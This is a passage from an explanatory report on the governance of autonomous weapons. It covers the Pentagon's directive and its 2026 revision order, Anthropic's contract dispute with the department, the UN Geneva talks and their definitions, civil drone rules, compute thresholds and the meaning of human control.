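It is hard to tell whether the review has ever stopped a weapon. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 congressional research report that found no weapon was known to have gone through it. When campaigners asked in 2023 whether this had changed, a Pentagon official declined to comment on individual weapons. Either the department had fielded nothing that needed review, or it had kept the reviews secret. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reports that the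 directive leaves out cyber weapons because other policies cover them.

#### The order to rewrite it

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum ordering the Pentagon to update the directive. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) gives the deadline as 90 days, and NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* as early September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version since, so the January 2023 text is still the latest public version.

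Democratic senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in a letter how the Pentagon would limit the risks if the revision sped up fielding or shortened testing. He was also concerned that the revision might leave commanders and operators less able to exercise judgment over the use of force.

Because the directive is an internal policy, the department can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. A statute would be harder to change. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, a Senate committee approved detailed rules in 2026, while a House committee's bill mostly required the Pentagon to update the directive. The association considered final passage uncertain.

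### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The department's AI suppliers can also limit the use of their models through their contracts. In 2026 this led to a public dispute with Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. On 9 January, the department issued three memoranda to speed up its use of AI, and Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) describes them as an agenda for "wartime speed". Hegseth also ordered a new policy requiring suppliers to accept any lawful use of their models. Anthropic wanted to keep two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

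Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in February that fully autonomous weapons might prove important for national defence, but that current models were not reliable enough to control them. He said that supplying a model for this purpose would endanger American soldiers and civilians. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, replied that the department did not want to use AI for weapons that operate without human involvement, but that it would not let a company dictate how it made operational decisions. Hegseth then declared Anthropic a risk to the military supply chain, and the company challenged this in court.

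The two sides disagreed more about who should decide what the military does than about what it should do at present. The Pentagon can reasonably object to a supplier setting conditions on military operations, since voters can't remove a company's management. But "any lawful use" is a weak limit on autonomous weapons when no US law bans them and the department can rewrite its own directive. Amodei's doubts about reliability are also consistent with the drone tests by Park and colleagues, in which the best general-purpose model failed on more than half of its real flights.

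A contract of this kind covers only the supplier's own models. Anthropic could refuse to let Claude select targets, but that would not stop a drone maker from using a small vision network it had trained itself.

### The UN talks

The talks in Geneva take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 states have joined. Its members banned blinding laser weapons in 1995. They decide by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement.

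A group of government experts held 30 days of formal meetings over three years to work on a text about autonomous weapons, which they officially adopted on 4 September 2026. The text is not binding. It sets out elements that a future agreement could contain, but does not settle what kind of agreement that would be.

#### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The experts describe a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Before the description was adopted, the group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, explained that it depends on what a system can do. According to the United Nations transcript, he added that the purpose of the design does not matter, and that the group had considered and rejected wording based on purpose.

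This differs from the Pentagon's definition. If a drone can find its own targets but orders forbid the use of that ability, it could be semi-autonomous under the directive and autonomous under the Geneva text. The chair's reading might also cover an interceptor built to destroy uncrewed drones, if it could attack a crewed aircraft too.

The chair also explained that people planning an attack have selected the targets if they have picked out a particular formation, but that the system is autonomous if they specify only a category and it decides which objects belong to it. An order to attack "that convoy" would therefore leave the choice with a person, while an order to attack any military lorry within an area would not. This distinction would help to classify Ukraine's Hornet drones if their makers or operators disclosed which kind of order the drones receive.

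It is less clear which parts belong to the system. The lawyer Aurel Sari notes in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that earlier drafts required the parts to be "functionally integrated", while the final text only requires them to operate together. In a modern network, one sensor may spot a target, a computer elsewhere may confirm it, and whichever weapon is nearest may fire. Sari argues that under the new wording, a sensor could count as part of a weapon merely because it can supply data. States might then have to review the sensor's legality, as they do for new weapons. The chair maintained that the two wordings mean the same thing.

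#### Prohibition and regulation

The negotiations follow what diplomats call a two-tier approach, in which states would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The first tier in the September text would prohibit weapons that cannot comply with international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war. That law already forbids their use, so this tier mostly makes the existing ban explicit. For other autonomous weapons, the text requires "control and human judgment", measures to reduce risk, and arrangements for responsibility.

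Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) welcomes these elements but reports that the United States, Russia and others insisted on changes that weakened them. The final version leaves out references to

- the design and development of weapons
- ethical considerations
- predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability.

The loss of traceability could matter because a duty to keep records would help investigators in cases like the 2020 attacks in Libya. The text still requires that people can understand how a weapon will be used and what effects to expect, according to the chair's summary in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

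The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) wants a much stricter first tier that bans weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain, and all autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC would also limit where and for how long other autonomous weapons could operate, keep them away from civilians, and require supervision with time to intervene.

The ICRC's *Working paper on critical elements for inclusion in a legally binding instrument* (2026) would also limit autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature. A tank is military by nature, but a civilian lorry becomes a lawful target only through its use, for example if it carries ammunition. The rule would exclude many of the targets that software is worst at judging. It would also rule out some lawful attacks on supply lines, which is one reason an army at war might reject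 it.

#### Where the main states stand

At the preparatory meeting in September, Russia said that existing law was sufficient and that each state should choose its own form of human control. It claimed that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war, but offered no evidence. The United States favoured non-binding guidelines, and WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) reports a US proposal to take five years to draft them. Israel also opposed binding rules.

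Turkey joined the consensus on the September text on the understanding that it created no new legal duties and did not require constant, direct human control. China supported developing rules as long as every state agreed to the next step, and Britain also wanted to keep the work within the convention. Austria wanted negotiations to start at once and complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute.

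Most states favour binding rules, although the counts measure different things. Human Rights Watch found that 76 states support starting negotiations, including 70 members of the convention, or about 55% of its membership. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries that support a binding agreement in principle, according to *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026). The group estimates that about a dozen countries are opposed, but under the consensus rule a single country can block an agreement.

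#### The outcome in November 2026

The convention's five-yearly Review Conference opened on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations. On 21 November, delegates instead agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* uses the verb "develop" and reports that some delegations had objected to "negotiate". The conference's president, Julien Thoni, said the work would clarify the weapons that states can prohibit and those they can only regulate.

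The new mandate is some progress, because the experts now have to produce an accord, whereas before they only had to formulate elements. But the states that opposed binding rules can still block them in 2028. Campaigners called the mandate "watered-down".

Supporters could negotiate a treaty outside the convention, as governments did to ban anti-personnel landmines. WGCU notes that the United States never joined the landmine treaty but eventually stopped deploying the mines and reduced its stockpile. A treaty on autonomous weapons might influence countries that don't join in the same way, though compliance would be harder to verify. Inspectors can count mines, but an autonomous drone may differ from a remotely piloted one only in its software.

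### Civil drones

Civil aviation rules normally make a person responsible for each flight. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration's Part 107 rules require a remote pilot in command for every small drone. Software may steer, but the pilot must be able to redirect the aircraft, and one person may not operate several drones at once without a waiver. In August 2025 the agency proposed a separate rule, Part 108, for longer flights beyond the pilot's sight. It would make the operating company responsible and let its staff supervise many highly automated drones without a pilot for each.

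EU rules define an autonomous flight as one in which the remote pilot cannot intervene. They exclude such flights from the "open" category, which needs no prior authorisation. In the higher-risk "specific" category, operators can run autonomous flights if they obtain approval and assign responsibility for every phase of the flight.

Neither set of rules applies inside buildings, where most of the racing drones flew. Outdoors, the American requirement that a pilot be able to redirect the drone would do little to prevent a collision at racing speed, because the pilot could not react in time.

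### Why computing thresholds miss these systems

Some AI laws use the amount of computation in a model's training as a sign of how dangerous the model might be. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer then has extra duties to test the model and report incidents. California's law on the most advanced models uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

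The racing policies come nowhere near these figures. Geles and colleagues trained their league-play policy in about 27 hours on one consumer graphics card. Suppose that card performed 10¹⁴ operations per second, a generous assumption. Over 27 hours it would complete

27 × 3,600 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 10¹⁹ operations

This is a million times below the EU threshold. The same card would need about 3,000 years to reach it.

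Running a trained policy takes even less computation than training it, which is why the MonoRace network fits on a flight controller's chip. The network needs about 10 million operations per second, since it does one multiplication and one addition for each of its roughly 10,000 values, 500 times a second. A compute limit low enough to cover it would also cover a vast number of harmless programs.

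The thresholds were reasonable for their original purpose, because a model trained with enormous computing power can do many things its developer did not plan, and it makes sense to examine it before anyone knows how people will use it. A racing policy can do only one thing, and its danger depends on the aircraft that carries it and the target someone gives it. Rules for these systems therefore have to apply to the finished drone or to its use. A threshold could still cover a large general-purpose model that serves as a planner and directs a fast policy.

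The EU AI Act would not cover a military drone, because it excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a company also sells the same system for civil use, it must comply with the Act for that use. EU countries remain bound by international humanitarian law, but the EU has no common rule on how much human control a weapon needs.

### Human control when decisions take milliseconds

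Campaigners have long asked for "meaningful human control" over weapons, but critics object that the phrase has no agreed meaning. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the United States told the Geneva talks in 2025 that existing law did not require human control and that states interpreted the term differently. The United States wanted the experts at the talks to spell out existing legal duties instead.

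Speed makes this objection stronger. Requiring that a person be able to stop each attack would rule out most missile defences, but requiring only that a person press the launch button would rule out almost nothing. If Frank Kendall is right that a human in the loop would lose a dogfight, any state that accepted the stricter requirement would also fear giving an advantage to one that did not.

Supporters of human control can reply that most decisions made in milliseconds concern steering. No state has proposed that a person approve each motor command. People can choose a target minutes before an attack and let software handle the flight. Similarly, an artillery crew chooses where a shell will land, even though it can't recall the shell after firing. The Red Cross draws a related distinction: it is concerned that an autonomous weapon, unlike a bullet on a predictable path, may attack something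 its user never considered.

On this view, control depends on how much the person who gives the order knows about what the weapon will attack. Suppose a lorry enters a stretch of road every two minutes, and an operator authorises a drone to attack any military lorry it finds there. A 10-minute authorisation would cover about five lorries that the operator has never seen, and a two-hour one would cover about 60. Limits on time, area and type of target therefore restrict the software's choices even when nobody can react fast enough to intervene.

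These limits work less well when a target's status can change in seconds. Soldiers who surrender or are badly wounded are no longer lawful targets, and Georgia Haines, a legal adviser with the Red Cross, told WGCU that autonomous weapons may fail to recognise the signs. A commander who gives an order 10 minutes before impact can't know whether the target will surrender in the final seconds. This is a strong argument for the Red Cross's proposal to have separate rules for weapons that target people. Human-operated weapons sometimes fail here too, but a person watching the video has a chance to see raised hands.

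Missile defence is the hardest case, because the software may have to select the target as well as steer. The crew mainly decides when to allow automatic fire and against what. The Patriot shootdowns showed that this control is not enough if the system mistakes a friendly aircraft for a missile. A rule could require an independent way to identify targets before a crew switches to automatic mode, or confine that mode to areas without friendly or civilian aircraft.

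"Meaningful human control" can therefore be a definite requirement for weapons that act at machine speed, but only if a rule specifies the limits that people must set in advance. Turkey reads the September text as not requiring people to control a weapon directly at every moment, which is compatible with such limits. Russia's proposal that each state choose its own methods would allow an army to set limits so broad that they excluded almost nothing.
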